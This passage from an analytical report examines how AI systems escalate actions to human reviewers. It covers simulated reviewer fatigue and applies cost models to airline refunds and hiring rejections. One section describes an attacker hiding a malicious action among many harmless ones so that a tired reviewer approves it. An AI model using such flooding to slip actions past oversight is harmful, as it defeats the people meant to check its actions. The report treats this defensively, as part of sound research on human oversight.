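| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if everything is escalated |
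|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The program allows dangerous actions itself if it escalates too little, but if it escalates too much, the reviewer gets tired and approves them. The safest setting is therefore below full escalation in all three cases.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness by hiding one malicious action among many harmless ones. In a simulation with a capacity of 25, a program that escalated 88% of routine actions let the attack succeed 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. A program that escalated 26% stopped every attack until there were about 100 harmless actions. By about 250, both programs offered equally little protection.

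Turan ran no human study and acknowledges that the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. Turan credits the idea to *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026), which also simulated human performance and left out short-term recovery. In Turan's simulation, the reviewer never recovers, even after a break.

The best evidence from real people is Anthropic's experiment, in which testers rejected fewer dangerous commands as a session went on. The result supports the direction of Turan's curve but not its shape, since testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start.

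The percentages in the table wouldn't apply to ordinary work. Turan chose difficult actions and labelled 83 of the 125 as dangerous, a far higher share than most reviewers would see. The program also couldn't block actions. An organisation whose reviewers are busy can hold the remaining actions until someone is free, or refuse them, instead of letting them through.

Even so, the idea of a capacity is useful in the cost model. Suppose reviewers who see the consequence stated start with a miss rate of 24.2%, and the rate rises by two percentage points with each review beyond their capacity. After eight reviews beyond capacity, the rate would exceed 39% and blocking would become cheaper than asking. The organisation could therefore limit how many cases each reviewer gets in a session and decide in advance what happens to the rest. It would have to test its own reviewers to find the limit, because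 nobody has measured the capacity that Turan assumes.

### Refunds

Refunds suit the cost model because the losses are mostly money and the airline can later check many of its decisions. If the booking record shows that the flight was flown, a refund would almost certainly breach policy, so a rule should block it. If the record also shows that the plane turned back, the case should go to a supervisor.

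Now suppose 3% of refund requests for unflown tickets are improper. Paying an improper request loses the full amount, wrongly refusing a customer costs €40, and a review costs €4. With the better reviewers from the experiment, a €260 request would cost an average of €7.80 to allow, €38.80 to refuse and €11.40 to review. The airline should therefore pay it without asking a supervisor, even though its policy requires approval above €200. Review becomes cheaper than allowing only above about €420, or about €535 if reviewers see just a short description.

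These numbers are invented and only illustrate how to set the limit. If customers learn that nobody checks refunds below €420, more of them may cheat. If 10% of requests were improper, the limit would have to fall to about €120. The airline can estimate the current rate by auditing a random sample of paid refunds and adjust the limit as the rate changes.

The formula also fails if someone applies it carelessly to large amounts. Wrongly refusing a €4,000 refund costs the airline far more than the €40 assumed here, and the customer may be legally entitled to the money. With these figures, though, the formula would make refusing every refund above about €4,000 the cheapest choice.

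### Hiring rejections

In a hypothetical example, an employer uses an AI tool to propose which applicants to reject, and 5% of its proposed rejections are wrong. Each wrong rejection costs the employer €500 in lost talent, interviewing an unsuitable applicant costs €100, and a review costs €10. The example assumes that recruiters accept 90% of the wrong rejections and overturn 10% of the correct ones. The 90% is close to the rate at which participants in the study by Wilson and colleagues followed severely biased advice.

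| Choice | Expected cost to the employer |
|---|---|
| Send the rejection automatically | €25 |
| Interview everyone | €95 |
| Have a recruiter review it | €42 |

On these figures, the cheapest choice is to reject people automatically. One reason is that *L* includes only the employer's loss, not the job and years of income the applicant may lose. If the wrong rejections fall mainly on one group, the harm is greater than the sum of the individual losses.

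The employer could raise *L* to include the applicant's loss, but it still shouldn't use the model to decide whether a person considers the case. Where the GDPR gives applicants a right to human intervention, or Colorado's law gives them a right to human review, that right applies even if the review saves no money or recruiters make mistakes. If recruiters have a high miss rate, the employer should improve the review rather than remove it.

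IMDA's framework describes how the recruitment software company X0PA leaves shortlisting and final selection to recruiters and hiring managers. X0PA trains them to recognise applicants whom the software may misjudge, such as those with unusual careers. Recruiters see the software's scores and reasons, which may lead them to follow a wrong ranking. The framework gives no figures on how many of the software's mistakes recruiters and managers correct.

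The cost model can still help an employer choose how to do the review. The employer could compare recruiters who see the score before reading an application with recruiters who see it afterwards, and count the wrong rejections that each group corrects. A person would decide every application in both groups.
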